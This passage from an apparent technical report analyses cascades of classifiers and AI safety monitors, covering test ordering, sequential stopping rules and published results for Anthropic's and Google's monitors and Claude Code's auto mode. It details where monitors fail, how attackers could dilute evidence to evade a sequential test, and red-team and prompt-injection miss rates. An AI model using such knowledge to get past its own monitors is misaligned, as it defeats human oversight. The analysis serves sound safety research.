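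Experiments with this method used medical data, where the later stages need more expensive tests. One task was to predict two-year survival from lung cancer, and another was to predict whether a rectal tumour would disappear after treatment. Costs are expressed as a share of what it would cost to give every patient every test.

| Method | Lung: area under the ROC curve | Lung: cost | Rectal: area under the ROC curve | Rectal: cost |
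|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, all tests | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Stages trained in turn | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Stages trained together | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Together, highest β | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

On two small datasets, of 82 and 78 patients, training the stages together gave a lower cost than training the same classifiers one after another. Accuracy also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. In a larger test, on about 33,000 possible lung nodules in CT scans, joint training roughly halved the cost, from 0.194 to 0.095, and also improved accuracy. Letting each later stage add the earlier stages' scores to its own made little difference on any of the three datasets.

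Raykar and colleagues fix in advance which tests belong to which stage. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Classifier Cascade for Minimizing Feature Evaluation Cost*, choose each stage's features during training, so an expensive feature can come early if it rejects enough items to make up for its expense. In their example, a spam filter limited to an average of 10 milliseconds per message could take 30 milliseconds to read the text inside an image if it rejects most spam by the sender's address in under one millisecond.

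A cascade isn't always the cheapest design. In *The Greedy Miser*, Xu, Weinberger and Chapelle (2012) train a single classifier with a penalty for each new feature it uses, proportional to the feature's cost, and no penalty for reusing one. On data from Yahoo's search engine, this classifier almost matched the ranking accuracy of an unrestricted one at a tenth of the cost. Chen and colleagues' cascade reduced the cost to a quarter, and a method that drops unpromising documents early reduced it to half. The methods can be combined, but an operator should compare any cascade with the best single monitor at the same cost.

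### When low confidence is a good reason to escalate

Most cascades escalate the items on which the first stage is least confident. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule also depends on the second stage. If *c* is the cost of escalating, measured in units of one wrong verdict, the cascade should escalate when

chance that the second stage is right − chance that the first stage is right > *c*

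Suppose the first stage has a 60% chance of being right about item A and an 80% chance on item B, while the second stage has a 65% chance on A and a 99% chance on B. A rule that escalates the item with the lower first-stage confidence would choose A, raising the chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points. Escalating B would raise it by 19 points.

The first stage's confidence is enough if it ranks items in the same order as the gain does. This happens when the second stage is equally reliable on every item, for instance. In the experiments, which used image classifiers, confidence also worked well when both models were trained on the full range of ordinary data. Jitkrittum and colleagues then tested three situations in which it worked less well:

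- **A specialist second stage.** The second model had seen every training image of dogs but only a few per cent of the other images. Low confidence sent it many images without dogs, which it handled badly.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. The first model was unsure about these images, but the second did no better on them, so escalating them wasted money.
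- **A change in the data.** Both models had few training examples of some categories that were common in the test. The larger model coped better with these categories, which the smaller model's confidence didn't fully reflect.

Safety monitors could have all of these problems. A reasoning monitor may be good at recognising requests about weapons but poor in some languages, or the policy may be so vague on a topic that no monitor can apply it consistently. Escalating every uncertain item would then use up the budget on cases the second stage can't settle.

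To address this, the researchers trained a small network to predict the gain from escalating. Its input is the first model's probabilities for all the categories, and it uses labelled examples to learn when the second model does better. In all three situations, this gave higher accuracy at the same escalation rate over much of the range. But the network sometimes fitted its training examples closely and failed on new ones.

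This may be harder to apply to monitors. An image classifier gives a probability for each of many categories, but a monitor may give only one number, so the network would probably need other information, such as the item's language or topic. Harmful items that A gets wrong and B gets right are also rare, so an operator may have few examples to train on.

### Cascades of language models

Developers also use cascades to reduce the cost of answering questions with language models. A small model answers first, and a larger one takes over if the first answer doesn't seem good enough. The $0.27 method in the 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues was such a cascade. Other systems escalate when the small model's confidence is low, or when its answers differ after it is asked the same question several times.

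An alternative is routing, in which a program picks one model for each question before any of them has answered. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, derive the best strategy for each approach under a limit on average cost. The best router chooses the model with the highest value of

expected quality − *λ* × expected cost

where *λ* is the price of a unit of cost, as in the previous section. They treat a cascade as a series of such choices. After each answer, the program compares stopping now with running one more model, two more, and so on. It may therefore continue even if the next model is weak, because a later one could be worth paying for.

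They also prove that a fixed confidence threshold is optimal only under strict conditions, including that each model's cost and the expected quality of the later models stay the same across questions. The cost of a reasoning monitor varies between questions, so the earlier rule of ranking items by gain per token suits it better than a fixed threshold.

The researchers then combine the two approaches in "cascade routing", which can start with any model, skip some, and try another after a poor answer. The table shows the area under each strategy's quality-against-cost curve, in per cent. RouterBench is a collection of questions with recorded answers from many models, and SWE-Bench is a set of real software problems.

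| Strategy | RouterBench, five models | SWE-Bench, ten models | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of models | 69.2 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Routing | 74.4 | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 73.0 | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Improved cascade | 75.2 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Cascade routing | 76.3 | 54.1 | 58.2 |

The large gains depend on knowing how good an answer is. For SWE-Bench, Dekoninck and colleagues assume that the program can check each solution with the benchmark's own tests, which a developer with a new problem wouldn't have. For RouterBench, they use each answer's true quality with random noise added. Routing does well on mathematics and coding because the program's input identifies the benchmark each question comes from, and each subject has a model that specializes in it.

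With realistic estimates based on the models' word probabilities, cascade routing was at most 1.2 points ahead of the alternatives. On one set of classification tasks with Google's Gemma models, the cascade with a fixed threshold scored 54.3, compared with 61.7 for a random mix. Escalating on a poor signal can therefore be worse than using no signal.

A monitoring cascade gains less from routing. Sending an item straight to B saves only A's 1 unit out of 21, and A has to run on nearly everything anyway to find the items worth escalating. Skipping A would matter more if A cost half as much as B.

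## In what order should tests be run, and when should testing stop?

Running monitor A before monitor B is an easy choice, because A costs a twentieth as much. The best order is harder to see when a cheap test rarely settles a case and an expensive one nearly always does. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, describes the same problem in factories, where an item has to pass several inspections and inspectors stop at the first failure.

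### The least-cost order

Suppose each test has a known cost *c* and a known chance *s* of settling the matter, the tests are independent, and testing stops at the first test that settles it. Mitten showed in 1960 that running the tests in increasing order of *c*/*s* gives the lowest average cost.

For example, one test costs 1 and settles half of all cases, and another costs 4 and settles 90%. Their ratios are 2 and 4.4, so the cheap test should go first:

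cheap test first: 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0

expensive test first: 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1

The proof compares two neighbouring tests, *i* and *j*, somewhere in a longer sequence. For a case that reaches them, the expected costs are

*i* then *j*: *c*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × *c*ⱼ

*j* then *i*: *c*ⱼ + (1 − *s*ⱼ) × *c*ᵢ

Subtracting one cost from the other shows that *i* should go first when *s*ⱼ × *c*ᵢ < *s*ᵢ × *c*ⱼ, or equivalently when *c*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ < *c*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ. Swapping *i* and *j* doesn't affect any other test, because the chance that a case gets past both is (1 − *s*ᵢ) × (1 − *s*ⱼ) in either order. Any sequence that isn't in rising order of *c*/*s* has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Swapping that pair lowers the cost, and repeating this eventually sorts the sequence.

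The resulting order may start with a test that is neither the cheapest nor the most decisive. For example, if test X costs 1 and settles 10% of cases, Y costs 2 and settles 50%, and Z costs 6 and settles 90%, Y would go first.

| Order | Average cost |
|---|---|
| By ratio: Y, Z, X | 5.05 |
| Cheapest first: X, Y, Z | 5.50 |
| Most decisive first: Z, Y, X | 6.25 |

The decision rule determines which test results let a monitor stop. If an agent's action has to comply with ten policies, the monitor can stop at the first violation. But if only one action in 1,000 violates any policy, the monitor has to check all ten policies on the other 999, so the order hardly matters. When harm is rare, it is only worth ordering tests that can clear an item.

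At the looser threshold used in the cascade, A clears about 90% of items at a cost of 1 unit per item, so its ratio of cost to fraction cleared is 1.1. B clears 99.4% at a cost of 20 units, a ratio of 20.1. If their results were independent, A should go first as long as it clears more than about 5% of items. The order affects only the cost, because the cascade flags an item only if both monitors flag it.

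### Dependent tests and more complex rules

The rule can fail when tests clear the same items. Suppose P costs 1 and clears half of all items, Q costs 1.2 and clears the same half, and R costs 4 and clears 90% of whatever items it is given. Ordering by ratio puts Q second, but Q can't clear any item that P leaves undecided. The order P, Q, R costs 3.6 per item on average, while P, R, Q costs 3.06. A sensible fix is to recalculate each ratio after every step, using only the items still undecided.

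Recalculating doesn't always find the best order. According to Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, finding it is NP-complete when tests may depend on each other in any way, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. There is, however, a fast algorithm whose cost is never more than four times the minimum. The review updates Ünlüyurt (2004), in *Sequential testing of complex systems*, which covers applications from manufacturing to telecommunications. Some of the main results are:

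| Version of the problem | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| Independent tests, one result can settle the matter | Sorting by ratio is optimal |
| Independent tests, at least *k* of *n* must be positive | A fast exact method exists |
| Independent tests, weighted vote | A fast method costs at most 3 times the minimum |
| Dependent tests, one result can settle the matter | NP-complete; a fast method costs at most 4 times the minimum |
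| Some tests have to come before others | NP-complete in general; easy if each test has at most one direct prerequisite |

A majority vote of three monitors belongs in the second row. If the first two agree, the operator can skip the third. If each monitor costs 20 units and the first two agree on 95% of items, the vote costs an average of 41 units per item instead of 60.

Tests are harder to order when the rule has several layers, such as "flag if test 1 is positive, or if test 2 is positive and either test 3 or test 4 is". Finishing one group of tests before starting another is optimal for rules with up to two layers, but for deeper rules it can be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy. Ünlüyurt notes that one published study wrongly claimed this approach was always optimal.

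The hardness results concern large numbers of tests. An operator with four monitors has only 24 fixed orders to compare. By running all four on the same sample of traffic, the operator can calculate the cost of every order directly, accounting for any dependence between the monitors. The number of options grows much faster if the choice of the next test can depend on earlier results, or if the operator can also adjust the thresholds.

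### Shipping containers

Port inspectors have to choose an order, thresholds and a budget together. Stroud and Saeger studied this problem in 2003 at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues (2006), in *Large Scale LP Model for Finding Optimal Container Inspection Strategies*, describe their test case, which has four sensors and illustrative prices:

| Inspection | Cost per container | Gap between average dangerous and harmless readings |
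|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | $0.32 | 4.37 standard deviations, but for only half of dangerous containers |
| Sensor 2 | $0.92 | 1.53 standard deviations |
| Sensor 3 | $57 | 2.9 standard deviations |
| Sensor 4 | $176 | 4.6 standard deviations |
| Opening the container | $600 | Assumed always correct |

Each sensor labels a container as more or less suspicious, and the inspector then releases it, opens it or sends it to another sensor. Stroud and Saeger assumed that a worse reading never makes a container less suspicious and that every sensor can affect the result. These assumptions left 11,808 possible decision trees. For each tree, they searched for the four thresholds that gave the lowest cost while detecting at least 81.5% of dangerous containers.

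The best trees cost $13.56 per container. They run both cheap sensors on every container, then send 14% to sensor 3 and 2% to sensor 4. Trees that use the same rule for which containers to open but start with sensor 3 or 4 can cost more than $148, so a bad order can raise the cost more than tenfold.

Five sensors would allow about 264 million trees, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. Boros and colleagues instead describe each strategy by the histories it can produce, such as "medium on sensor 1, high on sensor 3, opened". This turns the search into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve even when it is very large. A version with seven ranges of readings per sensor allows more than 10⁵⁰ trees, but its linear program has only about 133,000 variables, and a desktop computer solved it in about 33 minutes.

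The new method also lets inspectors use more of the information in each sensor reading. With up to seven thresholds per sensor, the cost fell to $12.07 for the same detection rate, 11% below the best earlier tree. With one threshold per sensor, fixed in advance where the two distributions cross, the best strategy cost $16.75. Choosing a single threshold well therefore saved more than using the new optimisation method with a badly placed one. A cascade of monitors can similarly use A's exact score by combining it with B's.

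With a limited budget, the best strategy may be a random mix of trees, like the mix of monitors A and B. A mix of two trees is enough if the budget is the only limit. Boros and colleagues add that smugglers find a random strategy harder to plan around. That advantage is probably smaller for AI monitors, because a smuggler risks a shipment with every attempt, while someone attacking a monitor can often fail and lose almost nothing before trying again.

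They also maximise detection within a budget instead of putting a price on a missed bomb, because people can adjust a disputed price until the current budget looks adequate. In *Experimental Analysis of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms for Port of Entry*, Anand, Madigan and colleagues tested how much such prices matter by varying the cost of a missed bomb from $25 million to $500 billion, the cost of a false alarm from $180 to $720, and the chance that a container holds a bomb from 3 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. With three sensors, only 3 of the 60 possible trees were ever the cheapest. With four, only 5 of the 11,808 were the cheapest in more than 1% of the runs in any experiment.

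Anand and colleagues call this stability remarkable, but their sampling exaggerates it. They drew values evenly from each range, so about 95% of the bomb costs were above $25 billion. When they fixed the chance of a bomb at Stroud and Saeger's 3 in 100 million, a different three-sensor tree ranked first in 99% of the runs. It opened a container after a bad reading on the first sensor or on both of the others, whereas the tree that usually ranked first opened it after any bad reading. Varying the sensors' thresholds had an even larger effect. In those runs, 15 different trees ranked first for three sensors and 244 for four. An operator who changes a monitor's threshold should therefore check the order again.

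### Wald's sequential test

Several weak test results can together answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Suppose an operator reads an account's messages one at a time to determine whether it belongs to an attacker. Each message has an 80% chance of looking suspicious if the account belongs to an attacker, and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, gives a rule for when to stop reading. As *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recounts, Wald developed this kind of analysis for quality control. After each message, the operator updates the likelihood ratio

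*L* = product over all messages of P(result | attacker) / P(result | harmless account)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each message adds or removes a fixed amount of evidence. If *α* is the tolerated false positive rate and *β* is the tolerated share of attackers missed, the operator should

flag the account when *L* ≥ (1 − *β*) / *α*

clear the account when *L* ≤ *β* / (1 − *α*)

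read another message otherwise

With *α* at 1% and *β* at 10%, the limits are 90 and 0.101. A suspicious message multiplies *L* by 4 and an ordinary one divides it by 4. The operator therefore flags an account once suspicious messages outnumber ordinary ones by four (*L* = 256), and clears it once ordinary messages outnumber suspicious ones by two (*L* = 0.0625).

The upper limit restricts false alarms because an attacker is at least 90 times as likely as a harmless account to produce any series of messages that reaches it. If 90% of attackers reach the limit, at most 1% of harmless accounts do. The same argument in reverse applies to the lower limit.

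| | Harmless accounts | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 0.4% | 93.8% |
| Average number of messages read | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Both error rates are lower than the operator asked for, because *L* overshoots the limits instead of landing exactly on them. Reading a fixed number of messages from every account would require nine per account to stay within the two tolerated rates. When attackers are rare, the sequential test requires about 63% fewer messages on average.

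Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the account is harmless or not. Their theorem applies only when observations are independent and have known, constant probabilities. It covers only the average, so about one harmless account in 30 would still need ten or more messages.

Attackers can make the assumed probabilities wrong. If they mix in enough ordinary messages that only half of their messages look suspicious, the test reads eight messages on average and flags 33% of the attackers. The limits guarantee 90% recall only if attackers behave as the operator assumed.

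### Why a chain of thought is different

A reasoning monitor also seems to collect evidence until it can decide, but Wald's limits do not directly apply to its score after each sentence, because the sentences are not independent observations. The monitor writes each one from the item and everything it has already written, so an early misreading can affect all the later steps.

Suppose the first sentence favours harm by 4 to 1, and the next three only restate it. Multiplying four ratios of 4 gives 256, which is past the limit of 90, although the evidence still favours harm by only 4 to 1. If every chain repeated its first step like this, the monitor would flag 20% of harmless items instead of 0.4%. Real chains are less repetitive, but Chegini and colleagues found that scores rose steadily on harmless items that the monitor eventually flagged.

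Reasoning can still improve a verdict, for instance by decoding a disguised request. But it works on text the monitor already has, whereas each new message from an account brings new facts. An agent's session is closer to Wald's setting because every command returns something the monitor hasn't seen, although the steps of a session also depend on each other.

Wald's test does fit repeated runs of a model on the same question, because each run starts from scratch. *ConSol* (2025) uses it this way, drawing more answers until one of the two most common is clearly ahead. The test shows which answer the model gives most often, but that answer may still be wrong. Repeated runs would also add little for a monitor like the one Na tested, whose verdicts rarely changed when it wrote its reasoning again.

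Another approach keeps the running ratio but doesn't assume independence. *E-valuator* (2025) uses the scores that a separate model gives an agent after each step. It divides the likelihood of the whole series of scores in a failed session by its likelihood in a successful one. In successful sessions, this ratio averages 1 at every step, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/*α* is at most *α*. For a 1% false alarm rate, the limit is 100, close to Wald's 90.

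Nobody knows the true probabilities of whole series of scores, so *E-valuator* estimates them from past sessions and sets the limit using separate, held-out successful sessions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that this weakens the guarantee, which then holds only with high probability over the choice of those sessions. *E-valuator* also controls only false alarms. An operator who wants to save money on harmless items needs a rule that clears them early and limits how many harmful items it clears by mistake.

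A steady score isn't a safe guide to when to stop either. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the answer would be right if the model stopped now from the chance that its eventual answer will be right. Suppose two chains of reasoning each have an 80% chance of eventually reaching the right answer, but stopping now would give a right answer 60% of the time for the first and 95% for the second. The model should continue the first and stop the second, but a forecast of the final result would be the same for both. Even a perfect forecast has no predictable trend, so a steady one doesn't show that further reasoning is harmless.

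The same paper warns that charts of accuracy against reasoning length can mislead. Easy questions tend to finish early, so the longest reasoning chains are mostly about hard questions. Those chains can have low accuracy even if no answer got worse as the reasoning continued.

### Experiments on stopping early

Most experiments on stopping early use mathematics problems. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The software checks at certain points whether the reasoning so far is enough, and if so it inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. Some checks read a signal that is already available, while others make the model write a trial answer, which takes more compute.

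One low-compute check temporarily adds the end-of-reasoning marker and measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) stops the reasoning once this uncertainty levels off. On two sets of mathematics problems, this used 12–22% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could do the checking for one with 70 billion.

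Software can also stop a chain of reasoning because it seems to be making no progress. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a method that either accepts the current answer or abandons the chain and passes the question to a fallback. For a monitor, the fallback could be a human reviewer.

Safety decisions may allow larger savings than mathematics, because reasoning changes fewer safety decisions. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), 70% to 97% of models' decisions to refuse or answer a request stayed the same after reasoning. However, those models were deciding about their own replies, not acting as monitors.

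The closest experiment on a monitor is in *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The monitor reasons in hidden steps, like CoLaGuard, but can stop before the limit of six. After each step, it calculates the probability that its next output would be the marker that ends the reasoning, and stops if that probability exceeds 70%. The researchers also trained the same models, from the same starting point, to answer directly.

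| Parameters | Average hidden steps | Mean F1 | Mean F1 when trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.68 | 0.827 | 0.815 |
| 3 billion | 3.26 | 0.844 | 0.830 |
| 8 billion | 1.61 | 0.850 | 0.830 |

Hidden reasoning improved the mean score at every model size in this comparison, whereas Na found no benefit from written reasoning in a similar one. But the mean covers three tasks, and most of the gain in the two smaller models came from just one, detecting whether a reply refuses the request. The 3-billion-parameter model with hidden reasoning was no better than the direct version at recognising harmful requests.

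With adaptive stopping, the number of steps didn't closely follow the difficulty of the items. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests, the 3-billion-parameter model needed only one step but took 4.1 on average. On HarmBench, where up to four steps helped, it took 4.7.

Stopping early also saved very little time. The 8-billion-parameter model took 57 milliseconds per item with an average of 1.6 steps, and CoLaGuard took 59 with six. The direct version, with no hidden steps, took 68, so other differences between the systems outweighed the time spent on the steps. Liu and colleagues report that their monitor is 14 times faster than GuardReasoner at this size, but nearly all of that speedup comes from not writing out the reasoning.

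In the CoLaGuard test described earlier, Sai and colleagues cut the reasoning short at the same point for every item. Two steps gave about half the improvement in F1 that six did, for less than a fifth of the extra time. The third and fourth steps added almost nothing, and the last two provided nearly all the remaining improvement. CoLaGuard had learned to use exactly six steps, which may explain why stopping at four worked so poorly.

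Stopping early saves more when a monitor writes out its reasoning, because each sentence uses many tokens. An operator could treat points in the reasoning, such as 50 and 200 tokens, as stages of a cascade and clear any item that scores below a threshold at one of them. The operator would set each threshold using labelled items that reach that point, as Viola and Jones did for their face detector, so the method wouldn't need the reasoning steps to be independent. Stopping early to flag an item saves almost nothing when harm is rare, so the monitor could finish its reasoning on anything it hasn't cleared.

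The savings would depend heavily on the few very long chains that can account for most of the bill. If those chains are long because the monitor is uncertain, its score may stay too high to clear those items early, and the operator would still need a token limit.

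## How well have cascades worked in AI safety systems?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have built cascades to monitor their own models and published some of the results. The savings are large when the first stage costs almost nothing, and they closely match the simple cost formula for a cascade. The error rates are harder to judge because each company tests differently and some tests contain only a few dozen dangerous items.

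### How much of the cost each stage takes

The first stage that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

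Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compared several cheap first stages on requests about biological weapons. Their best low-cost probe scores each token of a request, keeps a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token, and reports the highest average. A probe that averaged over the whole request did worse than the smallest language model in the test, since a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average of a long text. Another good first stage retrained only the monitored model's last layer and reused the rest of its computation. Either of these two first stages, followed by a full-size classifier, cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

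The probe was less accurate than the retrained layer, but it did better when the budget was below 5% of the full-size classifier's cost. In the study's illustrative figures, the probe costs 0.1% as much as the second stage and the retrained layer costs 4.25%, so an operator with a 5% budget could escalate 4.9% of harmless items after the probe but only 0.75% after the retrained layer.

Anthropic later built cascades to protect its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four systems:

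| System | Relative compute | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One monitor that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

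In the first cascade, a language model about a third the size of the second screens everything and escalates about 10%. If it costs 1 unit per item and the second stage costs 3, the average cost is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units

The first stage therefore accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of the total cost. Running the second stage on everything would cost 3 units, so the cascade reduces the cost by a factor of only 2.3. Making the second stage cheaper can't help much, because even a free one would reduce the total by just 23%.

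The newer cascade replaces the first stage with a probe that costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Its cost is roughly

0 + 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units

This is about an eighth of 1.3 units, as the study also reports. Most of the saving comes from the cheaper first stage. A free probe with a 10% escalation rate would cost 0.3 units, less than a quarter of the original cost. Cutting the escalation rate to 5.5% while keeping the old first stage would have saved only 10%.

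Cascading accounts for only part of the compute savings in the table. Because of a newer model and better software, the second stage on its own used about a third as much compute as the single monitor it replaced. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than that monitor, so cascading itself contributed only a factor of about 2. Anthropic puts the overhead of the newest system at about 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

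### The probe's training and results

The probe runs while Claude is still writing, so it has to judge unfinished replies, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore give more weight in training to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. They also average scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. A probe with neither change let through the most attacks.

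When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score gives a weight of 0.55 to the probe's score and 0.45 to the language model's. On stored red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the language model's than a second language model's did, which may explain why combining the probe with the language model worked best. A cascade built this way outperformed the language model alone at a hundredth of the cost. That saving implies escalating about 1% of exchanges, but in production the probe escalated 5.5%, which reduces the saving to about 18-fold.

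The newest system refused 0.050% of requests during a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the version of those classifiers in the table refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that version is 32%. The newest system also refuses more requests than the first cascade, which refused 0.036%.

The red-team results are weak evidence that the newest system is harder to break than the first cascade. An attack counts as a serious weakness in the table if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Testers found one serious weakness in the newest system in 198,000 attempts. At the first cascade's rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. The protected models, the rewards and half of the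 questions also changed between tests, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### A probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues tested their two-threshold cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks, with a probe as the first stage and one of three Gemini models as the second. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe is over 10,000 times cheaper than Flash, a cascade at that cost escalates about 2% of requests. The setting with the lowest error escalated more requests, 8% according to the main plot and about 3% according to an appendix, which makes it between 12 and 33 times cheaper than Flash alone.

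The test error is a weighted average of the error rates on nine test sets. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless requests that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false positives on a set of ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses on a set of attacks. The table shows six of the nine sets.

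| Measure | Flash alone | Probe alone |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on short ordinary requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False positives on short requests that resemble attacks | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on attacks over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Misses on known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Misses on automated red-teaming | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Weighted test error, all nine sets | 2.04% | 2.64% |

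Flash misses one in five of the automated red-teaming attacks, despite its test error of only 2.04%. The ranking also depends on how much weight the measure gives to misses. An earlier version gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5. By that version, the same type of probe scores 0.88% and Flash 1.32%, so the probe alone is better. The researchers changed the weight because the earlier version led to very high miss rates.

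The 95% intervals are wide, and they overlap for most settings of the cascade. Most of the uncertainty comes from training. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, and another 100 could produce a noticeably better or worse probe. They also drew the cost curve by varying the thresholds on the test data, which may slightly overstate the cascade's performance. A repeat of the study might therefore not confirm the cascade's advantage over Flash.

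The cost figures leave out thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning. This favours Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often wrote many more than the minimum of 128. Flash still had a lower error than Pro at every cost, so counting those tokens would widen its lead. The effect on the fiftyfold saving is less clear. If Flash writes the same number of thinking tokens for every request, leaving them out doesn't change the saving. But the probe escalates the requests that are hard for it to classify, and Flash may write more thinking tokens for those.

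### When the second stage overrules a correct flag

Claude Code's auto mode, which monitors the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, uses the same model for both stages. Some actions skip the monitor altogether, such as reading files or editing them inside the user's project. For the others, the model first answers "yes" or "no" in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reads the same prompt again with a different final instruction and reasons before deciding. Anthropic reports these error rates:

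| | False positives on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage correctly flagged. The two stages together miss 17% of dangerous actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% because there were only 52 cases. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate is probably an average over several runs, since it would equal 3.4 cases out of 52. It may also understate the miss rate on new cases, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52.

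In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Escalating more actions wouldn't fix this, since the second stage had already checked the ones that were missed. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside the user's organisation. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes a cascade with guarantees on either its escalation rate or its safety performance. It warns that replacing a probe's score with an expert model's can make a verdict worse. One remedy is to combine the scores, as Anthropic's newest cascade for Claude does.

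If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms per million actions and adds 104 misses. Leaving aside its running cost, it is therefore worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm usually does little harm here because the agent tries another way.

Anthropic doesn't give the cost of either stage. At the invented token prices used earlier, with 2,000 cached tokens of instructions and 500 new tokens, the first stage would cost $0.0007 per action. The second would cost $0.00145, because it can reuse stored results for all its input. Escalating 8.5% of actions would bring the average cost to $0.00083 per action, compared with $0.0019 for reasoning about every action. This cuts the cost by a factor of only 2.3, because the first stage has to read all the new text and accounts for 85% of the cost.

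### What Anthropic published in August 2026

When it made auto mode the default for some plans, Anthropic published results from several more tests. Together with the earlier figures, they show how much the miss rate depends on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 52 real dangerous actions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| 1,053 plainly dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 11% |
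| Attacks by Apollo Research, before changes to the monitor | 12% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after the changes | 7% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the monitor, and Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. On these, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This suggests the changes also helped against attacks Anthropic had not studied. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic.

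In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the one with paid testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Also, a language model graded the sessions.

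In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with planted instructions that try to hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode only 0.09% succeeded on average, less than one attempt in 720, so the monitor had almost nothing to prevent. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than testing a new one. With no successes in 72 scenarios, up to 5% of similar scenarios could still succeed.

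Anthropic stopped charging users on these plans for the monitor's tokens in August. In late October, it began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Topic filters and delayed checks at OpenAI

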